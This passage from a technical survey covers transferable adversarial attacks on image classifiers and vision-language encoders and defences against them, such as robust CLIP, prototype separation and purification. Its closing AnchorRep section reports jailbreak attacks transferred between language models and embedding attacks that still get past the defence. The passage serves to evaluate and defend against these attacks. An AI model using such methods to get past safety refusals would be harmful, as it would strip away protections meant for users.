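The evidence against the multi-layer Feature Distribution Attack is more limited. Its code was not available, so Zhao and colleagues compared their attacks with its published results in one setting, where the image starts as random noise and has no perturbation budget. When transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the feature attack with four layers and a cross-entropy term had a success rate of 65.8%. With the same number of steps, plain cross-entropy reached 69.3%, the logit loss 84.1% and Po+Trip 88.1%. On VGG-16, the feature attack was again lowest at 48.1%, and the logit loss was highest at 74.2%.

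The number of steps was the same, so too few steps cannot explain this result. The label-based attack reached 10.1% on DenseNet-121 in the original experiment. The most likely reason for the jump to 69.3% is random resizing, which the earlier baseline apparently did not use. The feature attack apparently did not use it either, so the comparison is between label-based attacks with augmentation and a feature attack without it.

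With a budget of 16, the five-layer version with cross-entropy reached 57.9% in ten steps, compared with 29.3% in 20 steps for the logit attack, though on different images. Feature information may therefore help an attack in a short run. These figures don't show whether it would still help after 300 steps with the same random resizing.

Gao and colleagues came closer to an equal comparison. They gave their attacks and the label-based attack the same augmentation, which averages the gradients over several darkened copies of the image. They ran each attack for 20 steps on ResNet-50 and tested the results on DenseNet-121. The label-based attack succeeded 3.5% of the time, Euclidean feature matching 2.9% and the quadratic loss 6.6%. The better feature distance still beat the label-based attack, but these success rates are far below what a longer run with random resizing can reach.

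Label-based attacks have also improved. *Logit Margin Matters* and its successor, *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), rescale the logits so the attack keeps widening the gap between the target class and the other classes. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) aims at the target label in many regions of the image at once. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it raised the logit attack's average success rate on three transformer-based victim models from 8.2% to 18.3%.

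Adding a feature term to the logit loss has helped less. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) uses a term that rewards similarity between the features of an image and those of a random crop of it, and reports only a small gain when this term is combined with the logit loss. The paper attributes this to the logit term dominating the feature term, since a logit can grow without limit while a cosine similarity cannot exceed 1.

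### Fine-tuning a label-based result in feature space

Running the two objectives one after the other avoids that competition. Feature-space fine-tuning, a method from 2024, starts with the image that a label-based attack has produced and makes a few further changes to it. (The "fine-tuning" applies to the image. The surrogate's weights stay fixed.)

The attacker first works out which features at a middle layer matter for each class. To do this, the attacker hides random parts of the perturbed image, computes the gradient of the target's logit with respect to the features, and averages the gradients over many such copies. The result is an importance map $G_t$ for the target. The clean image and its original class give a second map, $G_y$, in the same way. The attack then solves

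$$\max_{x'} \; \sum \big(G_t - \beta\, G_y\big) \cdot F_\ell(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad \beta = 0.2 .$$

A feature with an importance of 0.6 for the target class and 0.5 for the original class has a weight of $0.6 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, so the attack strengthens it. A feature with importances of 0.1 and 0.8 has a weight of $0.1 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = -0.06$, so the attack weakens it slightly.

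*Two Heads Are Better Than One* compares this method with a targeted version of the Intermediate Level Attack and with the paper's own variant, which averages the images produced during fine-tuning and gives later ones more weight. The label-based attack ran for 160 steps when followed by ten steps of fine-tuning and for 200 steps without fine-tuning, so extra steps do not explain the gains.

| Label loss and model pair | No fine-tuning | Intermediate Level Attack | Feature-space fine-tuning | With averaging |
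|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 44.9% | 61.9% | 60.4% | 66.3% |
| Logit, ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 70.0% | 73.5% | 75.3% | 78.6% |
| Cross-entropy, DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | 11.3% | 27.6% | 34.8% | 50.3% |
| Logit, DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | 37.1% | 49.7% | 49.3% | 53.2% |
| Logit, ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | 9.1% | 15.7% | 15.8% | 18.7% |

Fine-tuning helped most where the first attack was weak. With a slightly robust ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the logit attack already reached a 78.6% success rate on DenseNet-121. Plain fine-tuning lowered that to 76.0%, and averaging raised it only to 79.3%.

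These results are good evidence that a middle layer holds information that the label loss does not use. They are not evidence for using anchors, because the objective includes no target photograph or class average, and the direction of the change comes from the target's logit.

*Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (2024) combines the two approaches differently, by mixing clean features and learned disturbances into the surrogate's features during a targeted attack. It also uses feature space for augmentation rather than as a source of anchors.

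### Results from common benchmarks

Separate papers use different images, weights and settings, which a shared benchmark should remove. In the February 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues computed attacks on ResNet-50 and tested them on eight ordinary networks and five defences. One of the eight is ResNet-50 itself, so the published averages include the surrogate. Leaving it out changes the picture:

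| Attack | On the surrogate | Published average | Average without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 57.2% | 14.8% | 11.2% |
| Feature-space fine-tuning | 97.3% | 13.3% | 6.3% |
| Clean Feature Mixup | 99.1% | 37.7% | 32.4% |

The logit attack and fine-tuning have almost equal published averages, but the logit attack does nearly twice as well on unseen models. This contradicts the gains from fine-tuning reported in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. The benchmark's absolute figures also differ from those of Zhao and colleagues. With the same budget and 300 steps, the logit attack succeeded on VGG-16 22.8% of the time in the benchmark and 62.7% of the time in their test.

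Two differences may account for much of this. The benchmark's default attack uses momentum, while random resizing belongs to a separate category of methods. Wang and colleagues also recommend the newer public ResNet weights, which were trained with stronger augmentation and are more robust.

The benchmark also shows how easily measures get mixed up. Its only formula for success counts any misclassification, but the targeted tables must count only predictions of the chosen label, because most attacks score close to zero against the defences. One attack, OPS, is listed at 45.2% against an adversarially trained model on which no other attack in the table exceeds 0.2%. That figure looks like an error rate. If so, OPS's 37.7% average is too high.

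The benchmark does not directly test feature matching, because none of its five objectives designed for targeted attacks pulls an image towards an anchor. The highest targeted average in its tables, 56.6%, belongs to L2T, an input transformation that was not designed for targeted attacks.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) identifies another gap in such evaluations, which usually use only undefended models as surrogates. The paper models attack and defence as a game and compares an attacker limited to undefended surrogates with one who can also use defended ones. The second attacker's expected damage to accuracy was 12.6 percentage points greater on CIFAR-10 (3.73 times as large) and 4.2 points greater on ImageNet (2.15 times as large). These results are for untargeted attacks, but slightly robust surrogates also improved targeted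 transfer in experiments by Springer and colleagues.

### Does alignment with a target mean recovery?

Papers on vision-language models often cite a rise in the attacked encoder's own similarity score as evidence that an image now carries the target's meaning. The attack maximises that score, so it will rise whether or not any other model notices the target. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, examined when the score also predicts what an independent model finds. They distinguish five levels of evidence:

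- L0: the researchers have defined a target. The image need not have changed at all.
- L1: the attacked encoder places the image closer to the target.
- L2: an independent model finds evidence of the target in the image.
- L3: the change reaches a caption, an answer or a search result.
- L4: people perceive the target, in a study with a plan registered in advance.

Success at one level does not imply success at the next. The experiments cover L1 and L2.

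The independent judge was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. For each label $a$ with logit $z_a$, Yang and Zhou compute a margin over the other labels,

$$m_a = z_a - \log\Big(\text{average of } e^{z_c} \text{ over all } c \ne a\Big).$$

The evidence for the target is the rise in its margin from the clean to the attacked image, minus the average rise for 16 other labels drawn at random. If the target's margin rises by 3 and the other labels' margins rise by 1 on average, the evidence is 2. The subtraction removes changes that raise the margins of many labels at once.

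Before the main tests, they checked the judge with real photographs. It had to recognise clean examples of the target classes and register more evidence as they blended more of a real target photograph into the source image. It met the second requirement at every blend level. An equal blend scored 5.37, which they fixed in advance as the reference level. Clean images and shuffled targets served as negative controls.

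The first main study attacked ordinary CLIP and two versions fine-tuned on adversarial images, FARE and TeCoA. In 20 steps, the attack pulled each image towards the embedding of a target text and away from that of the image's true class. Each row below covers 300 image-target pairs.

| Encoder | Budget | Similarity to target text | Evidence on the judge | Target in the judge's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
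| CLIP | 16/255 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 1.0% |
| FARE | 16/255 | 0.35 | 2.44 | 8.0% |
| TeCoA | 16/255 | 0.28 | 3.16 | 12.3% |
| CLIP | 64/255 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.3% |
| FARE | 64/255 | 0.38 | 3.40 | 19.0% |
| TeCoA | 64/255 | 0.32 | 5.24 | 29.3% |

Ordinary CLIP had the highest similarity to the target but the least evidence of it. In an exploratory run on CLIP with the largest budget, optimising harder with a 100-step attack raised the similarity from 0.49 to 0.63 but lowered the evidence from 0.75 to 0.61. With a budget of 4/255, all three encoders were close to zero.

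No condition reached the reference level. TeCoA at 64/255 missed it by 2.4%, but when Yang and Zhou repeated the blending test on other images, the equal blend scored 4.65, a level TeCoA would have passed. They do not resolve this discrepancy. A budget of 64/255 is about a quarter of the brightness range, far more than most attackers could hide.

Within each robust encoder, images with a larger gain in similarity tended to show more evidence, with rank correlations from 0.24 to 0.51. Within ordinary CLIP, the correlation was about zero. A second study added SigLIP, an encoder trained with a different objective, and two other robust versions of CLIP, which again did better than ordinary CLIP. SigLIP had the lowest similarity and the least evidence, contrary to Yang and Zhou's prediction that encoders with higher similarity would yield less evidence. The similarity score can therefore help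 rank images attacked on one robust encoder, but not compare encoders.

All the targets were texts. The attacks on vision-language models by Zhao, Pang and colleagues transferred better with an image as the anchor than with a sentence, so the results for ordinary CLIP might improve with image anchors. The encoders were also released models that differ in more than robustness, so the study cannot show that robust training caused the difference.

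### Success judged by language models

Tests on commercial models usually work at L3. The victim describes the attacked image, and a language model judges whether the description matches the target. This reflects the attacker's goal better than a similarity score on the surrogate, but the judge adds uncertainty. Yang and Zhou list judging protocols among the known sources of distortion in attack evaluations. Success rates also depend heavily on the judge's threshold and can differ widely between papers, even for the same attack and victim.

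Their controls would also work in such tests. Researchers could score each description against the wrong target pictures as well as the right one. An attack that makes the victim reply with something generic, such as "a person outdoors", would then score low because the same words fit many pictures. Researchers could also test images blended with the real target picture to find how much of the target an image must contain before the judge passes it. In the 2026 tests of commercial models, the weakest attack scored near zero. This shows only that the judge does not pass arbitrary pairs, not how it treats vague descriptions from a strong attack.

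Keywords chosen by people make the standard for success more explicit. But the M-Attack tests still used GPT-4o to match descriptions to those keywords, including when GPT-4o was also the model under attack. Having people score a sample of the same descriptions would directly measure the judge's error.

### What a fair test holds fixed

To find out whether an anchor improves on a label, researchers have to change the objective and keep the rest of the attack the same. Five settings matter most:

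- The surrogate has to be the same network with the same weights, since two public versions of ResNet-50 can differ in robustness. If one method may use a defended surrogate or several surrogates, so may the other.
- The budget should be equal, and preferably the test should cover more than one. Very small budgets are uninformative for targeted attacks: at 4/255, the work on shared vulnerabilities found success rates close to zero for most methods.
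- Each attack should run until its success on held-out models stops rising. Equal step counts are fair only if both attacks have converged by then.
- Both objectives need the same augmentation, especially random resizing.
- The target labels should be identical for each image and include low-ranked classes.

Attacks that run for the same number of steps can take different amounts of time. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks and argue for comparing them at equal running time, because a real attacker cares about success within a given period. That could favour feature matching at a middle layer, where each step skips the surrogate's later layers. It would disadvantage methods that first train thousands of classifiers, unless the attacker spreads the training time over many images.

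Suya and colleagues also found that some papers' attacks beat older ones only because the attacker was given more knowledge. The Activation Attack needs a library of target photographs, and the Feature Distribution Attack needs a labelled training set, but the logit attack needs neither. A fair baseline would let the label-based attacker use those images too, for example to fine-tune the surrogate.

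A fair comparison also needs to treat the images from every attack the same way. Wang and colleagues warn in their benchmark that several studies test perturbed images with fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file cannot store. They recommend saving every image as a PNG or JPG before passing it to the victim model.

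## Defences that reshape or protect the feature space

A feature-matching attack works because small pixel changes can move an image's features from one class's region into another's. A defence can train the network to keep perturbed features near their own class, or it can move the classes further apart.

Suppose a classifier gives each image the label of the nearest prototype. Let $D$ be the distance from the correct prototype to its closest rival, and $r$ the distance from the image's features to the correct prototype. The features then have to move at least $D/2 - r$ before the label can change. With $D = 10$ and $r = 2$, that is 3 units. If $\delta$ is the furthest that any perturbation within the budget can move them, the label is safe when

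$$\delta < \frac{D}{2} - r .$$

Multiplying every feature by two would double all three quantities but provide no protection. Separating the classes therefore helps only if $\delta$ does not grow with $D$.

A defence can also look stronger than it is when it is tested with an unsuitable attack. This happened with OpenMax when attackers targeted artificial logits instead of its stored class means. The most informative test uses an attacker who knows the defence and targets the features it protects.

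### Early attempts to separate the classes

In *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) measured how far an untargeted attack moves the features of CIFAR-10 images. In an undefended network, the perturbed images were 3.6 times as far from clean images of their own class as those clean images were from one another. Ordinary adversarial training reduced the ratio to 1.34.

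To reduce it further, they added a triplet loss to adversarial training. Each triplet contains a perturbed image $x'$, a clean image $x_p$ of the same class and a clean image $x_n$ of another class. With $h$ for the features just before the final layer and $d$ for a distance based on the angle between them, the loss is

$$\max\big(d(h(x'), h(x_p)) - d(h(x'), h(x_n)) + m,\; 0\big).$$

The triplet loss reaches zero once the perturbed image $x'$ is closer to its own class than to the other class by the margin $m$, which was 0.03 on CIFAR-10. Papers on triplet losses call $x'$ the "anchor", although nothing is pulled towards a fixed point. The method uses the closest image of another class in a small random batch as $x_n$.

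Under the strongest attack, with a budget of 8/255, the model trained with the triplet loss classified 50.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 45.2% for ordinary adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was about one point lower. When Mao and colleagues picked $x_n$ at random, accuracy under attack fell to 45.6%, so nearly all of the gain came from pushing images away from the nearest images of other classes. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the gain was only 1.2 points, and clean accuracy fell from 44.8% to 40.9%.

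All the attacks in these tests were untargeted, and none used the triplet loss or aimed at features. Mao and colleagues chose untargeted attacks because they are harder to defend against. That is a good reason, but label-based attacks can miss perturbations that a feature-matching attack would find.

Nakka and Salzmann (2020), in *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features*, tried to make a classifier robust only by separating the features of different classes, without training on adversarial images. They worked with 200 bird species and 196 car models, where different classes look alike. Their network learns ten prototypes per class, each representing an object part such as a beak. One loss pulls the features of important image regions towards the nearest prototype of the correct class, and another pushes them away from the nearest prototype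 of any other class.

On the bird images, with VGG-16 and an attack budget of 8/255, one version of the network classified 21.8% of attacked images correctly. An adversarially trained network of the same design classified 16.9% correctly. Its clean accuracy was 54.9%, compared with 80.4% for the separated network.

The car results suggest that such figures are too optimistic. Another version of the network scored 32.9% when the attacker had its weights, but only 23.4% against adversarial images transferred from a different VGG-16. An attacker with the weights could also use the transferred images, so the direct attack must have missed perturbations that work. The older prototype network that the method builds on scored 27.8% in the same transfer test. The attacks with access to the weights used only the label loss and did not target a rival class's prototype.

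### Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes

Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, combined separation with adversarial training. Their method, Adv-DPNP, gives each class $j$ one learned vector $c_j$, which serves as both the class's prototype and its weights in the final layer. All the prototypes have the same length, $\alpha = 40$, and the probability of class $j$ is

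$$p_j(x) = \frac{e^{c_j \cdot h(x)/\alpha}}{\sum_k e^{c_k \cdot h(x)/\alpha}} .$$

Because the lengths are equal, the class with the highest probability is always the one with the nearest prototype.

Training combines three losses. The positive loss adds a pull towards the correct prototype to the usual cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pos}}(x, y) = -\log p_y(x) + \frac{\lambda_1}{2}\,\|h(x) - c_y\|_2^2 .$$

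The negative loss pushes each of the $M$ prototypes away from its nearest rival, $c_j^{\mathrm{neg}}$. With $i$ running over the entries of the vectors, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{neg}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_i \big|c_{j,i} - c^{\mathrm{neg}}_{j,i}\big|^{1/2} .$$

The square root makes the push strongest between prototypes that are close together. Widening a gap from 1 to 2 lowers the sum by 0.41, while widening it from 9 to 10 lowers it by only 0.16. Finally, a consistency loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'))$, penalises differences between the predictions for a clean image and its perturbed copy. For $N$ training images, the total is

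$$\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{neg}} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pos}}(x_n, y_n) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pos}}(x'_n, y_n) + \lambda_3\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}(x_n, x'_n)\Big].$$

On CIFAR-10, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are 0.1 and $\lambda_3$ is 2.

During training, clean images update both the network and the prototypes, while perturbed images update only the layers that compute the features. The prototypes stay fixed for perturbed images, whose features lie partway towards other classes and could otherwise drag the prototypes out of place.

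The table compares Adv-DPNP with other forms of adversarial training on ResNet-18, all with a budget of 8/255. TRADES also penalises differences between clean and perturbed predictions, and AT-HE scales features and weights to a fixed length. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
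| No defence | 94.4% | 0% | 76.2% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 48.2% | 57.9% | 25.0% |
| TRADES | 81.4% | 49.0% | 58.0% | 25.1% |
| AT-HE | 80.3% | 47.3% | 57.1% | 25.7% |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.6% | 49.2% | 59.8% | 25.4% |

Adv-DPNP mainly improves clean accuracy, which is 0.8 to 1.8 points higher than the best rival's. Under AutoAttack, it leads by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and trails AT-HE by 0.3 points on CIFAR-100, differences small enough to arise from chance in training.

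Yet the method separated the prototypes almost as far as possible. The largest angle that can separate every pair of ten vectors is 96.4°, and on CIFAR-10 the average angle between a prototype and its nearest neighbour was 95.3°. With ordinary adversarial training, the corresponding angle between class weights was 73.9°, yet accuracy under attack was only one percentage point lower. This fits the inequality above, in which a larger $D$ helps little if perturbations can also move the features further.

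Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues did test an attacker who knows the defence. This attacker maximised the full training loss, which includes the distance to the correct prototype, and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 53.7% to 53.4% compared with a cross-entropy attack of the same kind. AutoAttack did more damage than either. The attacker pushed features away from the correct prototype but did not pull them towards a chosen rival $c_t$, as a feature-matching attack would. That attack would minimise

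$$\|h(x') - c_t\|_2^2 = \|h(x')\|_2^2 + \alpha^2 - 2\,c_t \cdot h(x') .$$

The last term is a multiple of the target's logit, so at this layer the missing attack would closely resemble a targeted attack that uses labels. Matching features at an earlier layer would be a more informative test, because the prototypes do not directly constrain those features.

### Robust CLIP encoders

A more robust version of CLIP's image encoder could protect all the vision-language models that reuse it, but ordinary adversarial training damages CLIP's ability to recognise classes from their names. According to the review *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), the paper that introduced the TeCoA method was the first to attribute this damage to a loss of alignment between images and texts.

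TeCoA keeps the text embeddings of the ImageNet class names fixed and trains the image encoder on perturbed images. Its loss is cross-entropy over the cosine similarities between the image and class-name embeddings, so it needs labelled images. The original version used a perturbation budget of 1/255 and two attack steps (*Quality Text, Robust Vision*, 2025). Later work usually follows the stronger recipe in *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which uses ten attack steps and two passes through ImageNet.

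Schlarmann and colleagues also introduced FARE, which uses neither labels nor texts. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $f_0$, and trains the new encoder $f$ to minimise

$$\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|f(x') - f_0(x)\|_2^2 .$$

FARE trains the encoder against an untargeted attack on the embedding. For each training image, an attacker searches for the perturbation that moves the embedding furthest from its original clean value, and the encoder learns to undo that movement. This training aims to reduce $\delta$ directly.

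TeCoA has two weaknesses that FARE avoids. It preserves alignment only with ImageNet's class names, so the embeddings of other subjects can drift. It also controls only the direction of an embedding, whereas models such as LLaVA use its length too. FARE keeps the embeddings of clean images close to those from the original encoder, so a developer can swap in the new encoder without retraining the rest of the model.

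The table shows the average scores of LLaVA-1.5-7B on two captioning and two question-answering datasets. The attacker had access to all the model's weights and tried to make its answers worse. The number after each encoder's name is its training budget.

| Image encoder | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
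| FARE, 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

At the larger training budget, TeCoA lowers performance on clean images by 21 points and FARE lowers it by 11. On OpenFlamingo, another vision-language model, the losses were 11.1 and 5.5 points. FARE's smaller loss does not depend on ImageNet training. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the methods after training on captioned web images, and FARE again kept more clean accuracy than TeCoA in almost every classification test.

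Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that their encoder makes hidden attacks on users of these models impossible. However, their tests attacked the model's text output and used budgets only up to 4/255, while most embedding-matching attacks on vision-language models use 8/255 or 16/255. Yang and Zhou instead targeted the embeddings of both encoders with full knowledge of their weights, and the resulting images carried more evidence of the target than those computed on ordinary CLIP. A robust encoder seems to force the attacker to make the image look more like the target, so other models may recognise the target too.

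### Purifying the image first

Input purification tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the encoder, without changing the encoder itself. The simplest methods store each colour value with fewer bits or compress the image as a JPEG. ComDefend compresses and rebuilds the image with a neural network. DiffPure adds noise to the image, then reconstructs a clean version with a diffusion model, a generator trained to remove noise.

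Wang and colleagues ran embedding-matching attacks through all four. The table gives the share of replies that matched the target, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. "One picture" refers to AttackVLM's image matching, and SGHA-Attack matches several generated pictures at several layers.

| Purification | BLIP-2, one picture | BLIP-2, SGHA-Attack | LLaVA, one picture | LLaVA, SGHA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
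| None | 82.8% | 94.7% | 61.0% | 96.4% |
| 4 bits per colour value | 42.6% | 73.9% | 30.3% | 76.4% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 12.4% | 27.4% | 11.4% | 38.1% |
| ComDefend | 9.0% | 24.3% | 4.4% | 18.0% |
| DiffPure | 7.1% | 18.5% | 2.6% | 11.9% |

JPEG compression stopped most of the attacks, and DiffPure stopped more. UniDiffuser was harder to protect. SGHA-Attack still succeeded against it 77.1% of the time after JPEG compression and 27.2% after DiffPure. Even when a defence removes the target content, the model may not reply correctly. After DiffPure, SGHA-Attack still counted as fooling LLaVA in some way on 37.4% of images, though the purification itself may have caused some of those errors.

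These attacks targeted embeddings directly, but the attacker did not know about the purification. An attacker who knew about it could apply JPEG compression, or an approximation of it, at every optimisation step and optimise the perturbation to survive it. The results therefore measure how fragile existing perturbations are, but give little evidence of how well purification would work against attackers who expect it.

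Diffusion-based purification is also slow, as *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) notes. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) proposes a faster version, DiffCAP, whose noise and embedding computations take about 10 milliseconds per step. Against AttackVLM's image-matching attack, DiffCAP reduced the similarity between replies and target texts to about the level seen with clean images. AttackVLM targets embeddings but was not designed to evade DiffCAP.

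### Pushing one model's representations away from another's

If attacks transfer between models because the models share representations, making a model's representations less like those of other models should reduce transfer. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein et al., 2026) tests this idea on language models, using a whole frozen model as the "anchor" rather than a feature vector. It trains a small add-on to the defended model to lower the centered kernel alignment between the two models' middle-layer representations of harmful requests. Further losses train the defended model to refuse such requests and keep its behaviour on harmless ones unchanged.

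The success rate of attacks transferred from other models fell from about 36% to 1.1% on Mistral-7B and was at most 1.1% on the other four defended models.

The evidence that reduced similarity caused the drop is much weaker. Wertheizer and colleagues switched off the repulsion on Mistral and kept the other losses. Transfer still fell to 0%, although alignment with the anchor model stayed at 0.58 instead of falling to 0.28, so the losses that encourage refusal were enough to stop the attacks. Without repulsion, the model's refusal rate on harmless but suspicious-looking requests rose by 32 points, compared with 4 points for the full method, so in this test the repulsion mainly reduced unnecessary refusals. Repulsion without the other losses also stopped most attacks, but it damaged the model's ordinary answers, and that damage alone may explain the resistance.

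The correlations are also mixed. Higher similarity went with more transfer among related models (rank correlation 0.91) but with less transfer among models from different families (−0.34), the opposite of what the shared-representation account predicts. Klause and Bunzel had also found no consistent link between overall similarity and transfer in image classifiers.

AnchorRep was tested against attackers who had the defended model's weights. Their success rate fell in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model and rose in none, but attacks that directly changed the model's input embeddings still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models. No test included an attack designed to pull the middle-layer representations back towards those of the anchor model, which would have been the most direct way to counter the repulsion.
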